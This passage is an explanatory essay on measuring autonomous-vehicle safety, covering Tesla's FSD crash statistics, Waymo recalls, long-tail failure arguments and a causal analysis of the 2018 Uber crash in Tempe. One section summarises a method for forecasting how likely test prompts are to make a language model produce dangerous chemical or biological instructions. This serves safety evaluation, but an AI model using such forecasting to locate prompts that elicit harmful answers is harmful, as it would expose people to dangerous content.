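Analysts can check for such clusters by comparing the variance of daily counts with their average, since the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. When Tesla did this for airbag crashes over 304 days, manually driven Teslas on highways averaged 8.0 crashes a day with a variance of 29.3, or 3.7 times the average. Bad weather and holiday traffic may explain the difference. Tesla therefore switched to a model that allows for clustering and gives wider intervals. For FSD on highways, the ratio was 1.04, but those cars together averaged less than one airbag crash every two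 days, and clusters are hard to detect in counts that small.

### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Several of these problems came up in a dispute over how safe FSD is. In 2025, Tesla executives said cars using it were ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters reporters examined the claim with the help of 11 traffic-safety researchers, in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). In June 2026, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited the investigation in a letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), that asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's figures.

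The senators' first objection was that Tesla had compared different kinds of crash. Tesla counted crashes that set off airbags for its own cars but tow-away crashes for the average American driver, and many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, and Tesla's advantage fell from a factor of ten to about three.

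The senators also objected to the choice of cars. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for vehicles in the US, and many of the older cars lack safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from FSD ten seconds before a crash, Tesla would count it as a crash under manual driving.

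Finally, a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Koopman wrote in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that he knew of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had never received data. If so, the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing from the data.

Tesla didn't answer Reuters's detailed questions, but it defends its method on its website. Tesla chose the tow-away data because it considered them the closest match in severity to its own "major" crashes. The government's broader sample consists mostly of crashes with only property damage. Tesla also pointed out that many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, including an estimated 32% of those with injuries, which makes average drivers look safer than they really are. The choice of tow-away data is still hard to justify because, as Reuters noted, the same federal source included airbag crashes.

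Tesla's better argument is that the most direct comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and off. Both groups use the same sensors and definitions, and Tesla can restrict the manual group to cars with modern safety features. From January to October 2025, North American Teslas using FSD on the company's newer hardware had 382 airbag crashes in 1.91 billion miles. Manually driven Teslas with those safety features had 12,668 in 25 billion miles, about 2.5 times as many per mile.

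But 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer, compared with 46% of the manual miles. To adjust for this, we can multiply the manual crash rate on each type of road by the FSD miles on that type. Manual driving would have produced about 750 crashes over those miles, compared with 382 for FSD, so the factor falls to 2.0.

| Comparison | How many times fewer crashes |
|---|---|
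| Tesla airbag crashes against all tow-away crashes | 10 |
| Airbag crashes on both sides, average US vehicles | About 3 |
| FSD against manually driven Teslas | 2.5 |
| The same, adjusted for type of road | 2.0 |

(The figures in the top two rows also include Autopilot, an older Tesla system for highways.)

The adjustment is still incomplete. Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and they may switch it off when driving gets difficult. The remaining factor of two could therefore come from safer driving, easier conditions or both. Koopman thinks a fair comparison might show that FSD is more dangerous, "or not".

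European figures are less certain because they rest on few crashes. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reported 12 crashes in 102 million kilometers with FSD, against 627 in 1,296 million kilometers of manual driving in Teslas. The crash rate in manual driving was therefore 4.1 times the rate with FSD, down from 5.2 times in July. With only 12 FSD crashes, the interval around the 4.1 ratio runs from about 2.4 to 8, before any adjustment for roads, so the fall may be due to chance.

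None of these figures measure how often the software makes a mistake, because a human driver supervises FSD and can prevent a crash by taking over. A failure may therefore recur many times without appearing in the crash statistics. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen videos of drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had not recognized people in crosswalks. Koopman notes that a car with an acceptable overall crash rate can still need a recall for a specific dangerous behavior.

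Nobody can calculate a crash rate from NHTSA's reports alone, because the agency requires companies to report certain crashes but not how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. NHTSA considers the reports an early warning of possible defects rather than a way to compare companies. The senators wanted it to also collect mileage, road types, and incidents without a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. They also complained that Tesla routinely redacts details of its crashes. Without those details, outsiders cannot sort the crashes into failure classes. Kirkham (2026) reported that NHTSA was reviewing the letter and that Tesla had not responded to requests for comment.

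### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

With a language model, unlike in a road test, testers can use token probabilities to work out how likely a prompt is to produce a particular dangerous answer, even if that answer never appears. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used it in tests on a few hundred prompts to predict failures among many thousands.

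Their method relies on extreme-value theory, which concerns the largest values in a sample rather than the typical ones. Testers first calculate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, the extreme scores follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, in which

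ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for high scores, where a and b are constants. On a graph, the most dangerous prompts therefore lie close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

If the pattern holds, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same amount. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.01% probability of producing instructions for making a poison, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% probability. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying −ln p by 0.75 again gives a forecast of about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and doing so once more gives about 2% for the worst of 100,000. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failures and could conclude only that the average failure rate was below 0.3%.

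To measure the method's accuracy, the researchers generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of sample size and model they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

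A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The direction of the errors also matters, because a developer who underestimates a risk may release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, underestimated it 72% of the time, probably because typical prompts are a poor guide to the worst ones.

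Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled actual answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method requires test prompts that resemble the ones users will send. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when the first attempts fail. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase, while popular chatbots receive billions of prompts a day. Extending the line that far assumes it stays straight beyond the tested range.

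The forecasts can still help a developer decide what kind of repair to try. Sometimes a few prompts have a high elicitation probability, and the developer can look for what they have in common. But if each of 500,000 different prompts had a probability of only one in 100,000, no single prompt would look dangerous in a test. The model would still produce about five dangerous answers, and the chance of at least one would be more than 99%. Blocking individual prompts would hardly reduce that risk, so the developer would have to change the model or check its answers before users see them.

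## Are a robotaxi's remaining mistakes a long tail of rare events?

A robotaxi company can face the same problem as the developer whose chatbot has 500,000 slightly dangerous prompts. Its engineers may repair every failure they see and still have almost as many the next year, because each new failure has a different trigger. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Koopman, 2018) argued that driving might have a heavy tail, or long tail, meaning a very large number of event types that are each rare but together too probable to ignore. If so, a company that tests its cars on the road and repairs whatever goes wrong (a "drive/fail/fix" process) may never make them acceptably safe.

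### Two systems with the same failure rate

Suppose two driverless systems each fail once per 100,000 miles on average. The short-list system has 10 types of failure, and each type occurs once per million miles. The long-tail system has 100,000 types, and each occurs once per 10 billion miles. Each company watches its cars for 10 million miles and then perfectly fixes every type of failure it has seen.

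Each company will record about 100 incidents, so a regulator who looked only at the totals could not tell the systems apart. But the companies will have missed very different numbers of failure types. By the Poisson formula, the probability that a type occurring r times per mile does not occur in t miles is e^(−rt). In the short-list system, rt is 10 for every type, so each has about a 0.0045% chance of being missed. In the long-tail system, rt is 0.001, and the chance is 99.9%.

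| | Short-list system | Long-tail system |
|---|---|---|
| Failure types | 10 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate before repairs | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Incidents expected in 10 million miles | 100 | 100 |
| Types the company can expect to see | 10 | 100 |
| Average failure rate after repairs | 1 per 2.2 billion miles | 1 per 100,100 miles |

The company with the short-list system will almost always find all ten types and have no failures left. About one time in 2,200, it will miss one, so its failure rate falls about 22,000-fold on average. The long-tail company makes ten times as many repairs, and its failure rate falls by 0.1%.

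More driving would lower the long-tail company's failure rate only slowly. Even if it fixed the cause of every incident it saw, it would need about 6.9 billion miles to halve the rate. Waymo reported just over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, the long-tail company would see about 2,700 incidents, and fixing the causes of all of them would lower the rate by less than 3%.

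Most real systems probably have some common failures and some rare ones. Suppose half of a system's failures come from five types that each occur once per million miles, and the other half from 50,000 types that each occur once per 10 billion miles. After 10 million miles, the company repairs all five common types and its failure rate halves. After the next 10 million miles, it again repairs every type it has seen, but the rate hardly changes. This plateau is the ceiling in the title of Koopman's paper. An investor who saw only the first result might expect the rate to keep halving.

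The example favors both companies because it assumes every repair works and the streets stay the same. In his 2026 essay on edge cases, Koopman pointed out that the world keeps changing, so new types of failure can appear while engineers are still fixing the old ones.

### Estimating what has not happened yet

Nobody can count the failure types that have never occurred, but the mathematician I. J. Good showed in 1953 how to estimate their combined probability. He credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good wrote about species: if a biologist has caught many animals, how likely is the next one to belong to a species the biologist has not yet seen? For failures, let N be the number of incidents and N₁ the number of types that have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident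 will be of a new type is

N₁ / N

To see why this works, suppose that type i occurs rᵢ times per mile and that the cars drive t miles. The company misses this type with probability e^(−rᵢt). On average, the combined rate of all the types it has missed is therefore

U = Σ rᵢ × e^(−rᵢt)

The probability that type i occurs exactly once is rᵢt × e^(−rᵢt). Summed over all types, this gives the expected value of N₁, which is t × U. So N₁/t is an estimate of U. Since N/t is an estimate of the total failure rate, N₁/N is an estimate of the share of that rate that comes from types the company has not seen. An analyst can calculate it without knowing how many types exist or how rare they are.

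After 10 million miles, each failure type in the short-list system has occurred about ten times. Almost certainly none has occurred just once, so the estimate is zero. The long-tail system will have about 100 types that occurred just once among its 100 incidents, because there is only about a 5% chance that any type has occurred twice, so its estimate is close to one. The mixed system's estimate is about 0.5, which is correct, because repairing everything seen so far will halve its failure rate.

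The estimate still depends on how analysts define the failure classes. If they put each incident in its own class, N₁/N, the share of incidents that are the only one in their class, rises to one, and a few faults look like a long tail of rare events.

Software could do some of the sorting. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, a University of California study, used language models to look for edge cases in NHTSA's database of crashes involving automated driving systems. In one analysis, the models searched the written crash narratives for high-risk words and phrases, and for descriptions unlike the rest. In the other, they extracted a set of variables from each narrative, and the researchers used hierarchical clustering to arrange the reports into nested groups by similarity and picked out the unusual groups. The edge cases more often involved odd behavior by the other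 party, people outside motor vehicles, something abnormal about the road, or an automated system that had disengaged.

The method may partly explain this result, since a search for high-risk phrases is likely to pick out crashes with pedestrians. The researchers also measured how unusual a crash was among reported crashes, which may differ from how rare the situation is on the road or in the training data. Their sorting also does not identify causes. If a design failure caused 50 similar crashes, those crashes would form a large, ordinary-looking group that this kind of search could miss.

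An analyst could apply the Good-Turing estimate to such groups, but the result would depend on how large the groups are. N₁/N ranges from one, when every report is its own group, to zero, when all the reports are in a single group. A crash database also omits incidents in which a car drives through a construction zone without hitting anything.

Even a good estimate of how often new failures will occur doesn't show how much harm they will do. Koopman illustrates this with a record of a million tickets for Powerball, an American lottery. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292 million, so the record has only about a 0.3% chance of including a grand-prize winner. Anyone using it to learn what Powerball pays out would almost certainly miss the most important prize. Koopman calls severe crashes the inverse of a lottery win, very rare per mile but more important than most events in the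 data.

### Bugs that appear once in 5,000 years

Conventional software also has many rare faults. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM estimated how often each known bug in nine of the company's products would cause a problem for a single customer. About a third of the bugs would each do so only about once in 5,000 years. Roughly 2% would each do so at least once every five years.

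The most frequent 2% of bugs caused at least 60 times as many failures as the rarest third, because a bug that appears every five years causes 1,000 times as many failures as one that appears every 5,000 years. Adams concluded that customers usually gained little by installing fixes for rare bugs they had not yet encountered, partly because a fix can introduce a new bug.

The IBM data support only half of Koopman's argument. They show that software can contain a great many faults that testing has almost no chance of finding. But these very rare faults caused only a small share of all failures in IBM's products, so fixing the common bugs prevented most failures. Koopman expects driving to be different because situations on the road vary endlessly. This is an intuition, but a robotaxi company could test it by calculating N₁/N from its complete incident records.

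A large fleet also encounters rare bugs much sooner than a single machine does. Two recalls that Waymo filed in November each covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If a fault occurred once every 5,000 years in each of those cars, it would occur somewhere in the fleet about every 13 months.

### Is a long tail an excuse?

The number of odd situations that turn into failures depends partly on how the car responds to them. A company could argue that it is not to blame for a long tail of failures, because there are many odd situations, each one almost never happens, and no engineer can list them all. Koopman accepts that companies cannot catch every edge case, but this argument leaves out the car's response.

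Human drivers also encounter things they have never seen before. Koopman thinks they usually cope because they can extrapolate from what they know, and because they notice that something feels wrong and reduce the risk while they work out what to do. For example, a driver who has never practiced with mirrors can still brake when one makes the road ahead look strange. In 2018, he argued that automated vehicles would likewise need a way to detect surprises.

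Suppose engineers give the long-tail system a monitor that detects 90% of the situations the system would otherwise mishandle, early enough for the car to stop safely or request help. The failure rate immediately falls tenfold, and the improvement covers types of failure that have never occurred. The company would have to drive about 23 billion miles to achieve the same reduction by repairing one type of failure at a time.

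Without such a monitor, the car keeps driving as normal in situations its software cannot handle, and thousands of different triggers can cause failures through this one weakness. Each trigger may be extremely rare, but every copy of the system has the weakness, so a long tail is in that sense a property of the design.

A weakness can be part of a design even if nobody knows how to build a better one. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not ask for help when it needs to. Even if it does ask, the remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand the scene. Company policy may also prevent the assistant from moving the car, and the car may have no way to detect the assistant's mistakes. Stopping is not always safe either, especially in front of an ambulance.

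A company can hardly be at fault for leaving out a monitor that nobody can build, but it still decides where its cars drive and how many are on the road. A long tail of rare events may excuse the company for missing a particular trigger, but it is also a reason to limit the service.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Quartz (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. The car's software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but the car slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect.

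Flooded roads with high speed limits are probably a tiny share of the miles that Waymo's cars drive, so this was an edge case in the everyday sense. But the software had detected the hazard, and its response on faster roads was to slow down when it should have stopped. One incident was enough to establish this, because a record of what the car detected and did next was better evidence of a design failure than a count of floods.

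Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. It made these changes on the day of the incident and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. In the earlier formula for the probability of failure, Waymo had reduced Q, the chance of encountering a flooded road, but had not yet changed F, the set of situations in which the software fails. Such a restriction can prevent accidents only if the company can predict where the floods will be.

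### Twenty-four drives into closed lanes

Waymo's freeway incidents are more useful for judging whether a failure recurs. The company's filing for its June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognized and responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

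Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These faults need different repairs, because better recognition would not help a car that had already identified the construction zone but entered it to avoid another hazard.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and gave remote assistants more ability to help. These measures can reduce the danger even when a car ends up in the wrong lane in a way engineers did not anticipate. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on June 25, and by June 29 it had updated every car capable of driverless operation.

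Between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents. On November 6, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice that Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quoted. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. (Potter gave November 5 as the date of the three-car incident on Highway 101, which would put it before the update. The later date in the recall notice fits better with the account in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, which placed the incident in the previous week.)

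California's freeway ban took effect on November 11. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED that the latest incidents happened after similar ones in May had led to restrictions and corrective actions. Potter reported that Waymo called the latest incidents "largely isolated incidents".

The incidents do not look like a long tail of unrelated events. The two recalls covered 24 incidents on at least five separate days. If the imaginary long-tail system had driven 400 million miles, which is probably more than Waymo had driven by November, the chance that any of its 100,000 failure types would have occurred on five separate occasions would be about one in 12,000. Waymo had also defined the class in June, as driving at speed into freeway construction zones, so the definition was not chosen to fit the later incidents.

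But this class could include several different faults, and the software changed between May and October. The November recall covered two generations of Waymo's driving system, while the June recall covered only one. A persistent weakness in how the software handles closures would explain all the incidents, but so would a series of separate faults. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would have to replay the October incidents on both the old and the new software.

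If the seven cars on May 18 all met the same roadworks, they would count as one occasion, like the taxis stranded by a power cut, but they would be better evidence that the failure was repeatable. An investigator would still need to know how many other Waymo cars had passed the same cones correctly. If seven out of eight cars drove into the closure, the software could not handle it. If seven out of 700 did, something more particular, such as a nearby truck, probably contributed.

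"Isolated" could therefore fairly describe the failure rate, but it is misleading about the cause, because Waymo had recalled its cars for the same general problem in June. Before the freeways reopen, according to Potter, Waymo must prove to the department that its cars dependably notice and handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and any other road hazard. This requirement is much broader than fixing how the cars handle closed lanes. To meet it, Waymo will probably need evidence of how its cars respond to situations that have not yet caused an incident.

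### Emergency scenes

In a letter to developers on July 8, NHTSA (2026) rejected the edge-case label for driverless cars' failures around emergency responders. The agency had identified "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked emergency vehicles, and others had failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and that the inability to detect and respond to such situations was a "functional insufficiency".

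Morrison's claim about the cause is separate from his claim about frequency, and it would hold even if emergency scenes were rare. A car that cannot recognize a flare has a shortcoming in its specification or performance, whether it meets a flare every day or once in ten years. Frequency matters more for deciding how urgently to fix it. A fleet working all day in a large city will meet emergency scenes regularly, even if any one car seldom does.

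The letter gave no incident counts or rates and named no companies. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggested that the details pointed to Waymo, which has the largest robotaxi fleet in the US. It cited a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases through March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo car, including one in which a police officer was responding to a mass shooting.

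These incidents show that the problem recurs, but not that it has a single cause. A car that blocks an ambulance may have recognized it but been unable to find somewhere to go, which is a different fault from failing to recognize smoke. NHTSA assesses defects by grouping incidents that share a fault condition, and Morrison did not identify one. His letter was a call to action rather than a formal defect finding. In it, he asked developers to present solutions at meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of July.

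One of Waymo's November recalls concerned a more specific failure of this kind, in which a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and was then in a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had completed a software update for the problem on November 6, before filing the recall.

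That collision involved an unusual sequence of events, but a passing bus can hide an officer at any busy intersection, so it may not be an edge case. If the software treated the hidden officer as gone, it could make the same error with a road worker or a crossing guard. Engineers could test this in a simulator by hiding different people for different lengths of time.

### How a safe fleet can have a design failure

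Waymo's main defense is its overall safety record. The company calculated that over their 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo also reported 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 95%.

These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury-causing crashes, of which about three caused serious injury or death. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human benchmark is right, Waymo would have had about 85% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark even at the upper limit. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found a smaller advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed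 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

This is also good evidence about the long tail, because the totals include crashes with triggers that nobody had foreseen. All the rare types of failure in Waymo's cars, however many there are, together caused at most about 185 injury crashes in those miles. A heavy tail of harmful failures on the same streets would have raised that number.

The evidence is weaker for freeways. An earlier version of Waymo's comparison with human drivers, using data through December 2025, covered only surface streets. Analysts also cautioned in Quartz (2026) that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. A good record on those roads is weak evidence of how the cars will behave when workers have moved the lanes.

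Crash totals would also be slow to reveal the closed-lane problem. The cars did not hit anyone in the 24 incidents covered by the two recalls, so none counted as an injury crash. If one in 20 such incidents had injured somebody, Waymo would have had about one more injury crash on top of 185, and its overall reduction would still have been 82%. A failure can be present in every car, recur after a repair and endanger road workers while barely changing crash totals.

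Road workers would bear most of that danger, while passengers and other road users might benefit most from fewer ordinary crashes. In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2024) wrote that the vehicles must avoid unequal risks and negligent driving as well as keep overall harm low. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he called a reduction in net harm "only the starting point". By this standard, Waymo should repair a known failure whatever its overall safety record.

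The record does matter when a regulator decides what to do in the meantime. If people who cannot take a Waymo on the freeway travel with a human driver instead, a ban may cause some crashes while preventing others. To estimate the net effect, California would need to compare robotaxis with human drivers on freeways and include the risk to workers in closed lanes, even if no car has hit a worker yet.

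## What can a causal analysis of an accident show?

Investigators reconstruct an accident to find its causes, which crash totals do not show. The method they use affects which causes they find. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates this well because federal investigators published an almost second-by-second account of it.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat so she could take over in an emergency. She had spent about five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show.

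### Chains of events

The simplest method is the "five whys", which comes from Toyota's factories. An investigator asks why the accident happened, then asks why of each answer, for about five rounds. In Tempe, one investigator might reason that the car hit Herzberg because the operator did not brake, she did not brake because she was looking at her phone, and she was looking at her phone because she ignored company rules. Another might reason that the car hit Herzberg because the software did not brake, and it did not brake because it never predicted her path. Both chains are accurate, but they would lead the investigators to different remedies, firing the operator or rewriting the software.

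A fault tree can include both. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. If the events under an AND gate are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the software mishandles one crossing pedestrian in 1,000, and engineers expect the operator to miss one hazard in 100. The predicted rate is then one collision per 100,000 crossings. The operator in Tempe looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving. Using 34% instead of 1% for the operator raises the predicted rate to about one collision per 2,900 crossings.

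The two events are not independent either. People tend to monitor a machine less closely if it seldom fails, so better software can make an operator less attentive. This problem is known as automation complacency. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) lists the poor treatment of such interactions as a weakness of fault trees.

The psychologist James Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people at the scene, while others are weaknesses that managers created long before. Several defenses failed together in Tempe, but Uber had also removed two defenses by switching off Volvo's emergency braking and taking a second employee out of the car. An investigator would want to know why Uber removed them.

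### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) for accidents that chain-of-events models describe poorly, such as those in which no part fails. She accepted that these models work well when physical components fail (Leveson, 2004). In STAMP, accidents happen because the system does not enforce a safety constraint, such as "the car must not hit people".

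A thermostat is a simple controller. It has a goal (20°C), a model of the room (the latest temperature reading), an action (switching the heater on or off) and feedback from a thermometer. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermometer, the room gets cold even though nothing is broken, because the model no longer matches the room. Leveson analyzes software, operators, managers and regulators as controllers too. Each can take a harmful action because of a wrong model or missing feedback.

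CAST, or Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, applies this idea to accidents that have already happened. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, presented the method, which has roughly these steps:

1. Name the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraint that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure: the people, organizations and machines that constrain the hazardous process, with the commands and feedback that pass between them.
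3. Ask of each controller what it did, what it knew or assumed, and why its action seemed sensible.
4. Look for flaws that cross the whole structure, such as poor communication or a gradual loss of safeguards.
5. Recommend changes.

The third step is an alternative to blaming individuals. The aim is to find out why unsafe actions "appeared reasonable at the time", according to the summary of a CAST report in MIT's list of STAMP research.

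In Tempe, the loss was Herzberg's death. The hazard was a car approaching a person in the road without slowing for her, and the constraint was that the car must brake or steer away in time. The driving software controlled the car, the operator supervised the software, and Uber's managers directed both the operator and the engineers. Arizona and NHTSA could have regulated Uber. (In a driverless taxi, remote assistants would also belong in the control structure, which matters for Waymo's school-bus incidents in Austin.)

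### The software's model of the road

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains most of the evidence a CAST analyst would need, although it did not use CAST. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

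The software predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal typical of its type, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the previous positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. As a result, it represented a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or traveling along a lane.

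| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
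| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to pass to the right of the "stationary" object. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so she was moving into the path the software had just chosen.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the plan was no longer possible and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

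Removing the pause alone would have made only a modest difference, because Uber had also limited how hard and how quickly the software could brake. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from Herzberg when the emergency began. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 meters if it reached full force at once. But the software was limited to 0.71 g and had to build up force slowly. Within those limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph even if it had started braking immediately.

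Uber used the pause and the limits because its engineers expected false alarms from a system still in development and wanted to avoid violent maneuvers in response. They expected the operator to act in a real emergency. Needless hard braking is also dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB did not attribute those to needless braking.

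### The operator and her employer

The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Earlier on the night of the crash, she had driven along the same stretch of road and looked down for 26.5 seconds in a row without anything going wrong. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency. It also concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

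Her managers could have seen this behavior, because Uber had installed a camera facing the driver's seat. They rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules, and they retrained nine and fired nine. Firing only the operator in Tempe would have treated a recurring problem as an isolated one.

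Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to make note-taking easier and reduced the crew to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had also set Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module could not prioritize between commands from the two systems.

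Each decision had a practical justification, but together they left almost everything to one operator. The engineers could tolerate weak predictions, limited braking and a one-second pause because the operator was supposed to take over. The managers could remove the second employee and leave Volvo's system off because the operator was supposed to be watching the road, but they rarely checked whether she was. In CAST, this counts as a flaw in the whole control structure, which someone reviewing the decisions one at a time could easily miss. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager.

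Uber's software also did not reflect what the company knew about pedestrians. Its training course for operators used motorized dummies to simulate people, including jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they met real jaywalkers on the road (the NTSB's report says "routinely" in one passage and "occasionally" in another). Uber was therefore preparing its operators for jaywalkers, although its software did not treat jaywalking as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

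Uber's testing had almost no outside oversight. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with a person inside. NHTSA invited developers to publish a safety self-assessment but did not require one.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight were further factors. A CAST analyst would not single out any of these as the main cause.

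### An unusual pedestrian and a design failure

Uber could have called this an edge case with some justification. Herzberg crossed at night, away from a crosswalk, near signs that prohibited crossing, and in front of an approaching car. She was pushing a bicycle with no reflectors facing the car. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which the NTSB thought might have impaired her judgment. Records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In their 37 earlier incidents, none had hit a pedestrian, so an analyst who relied on incident counts would have found no pattern.

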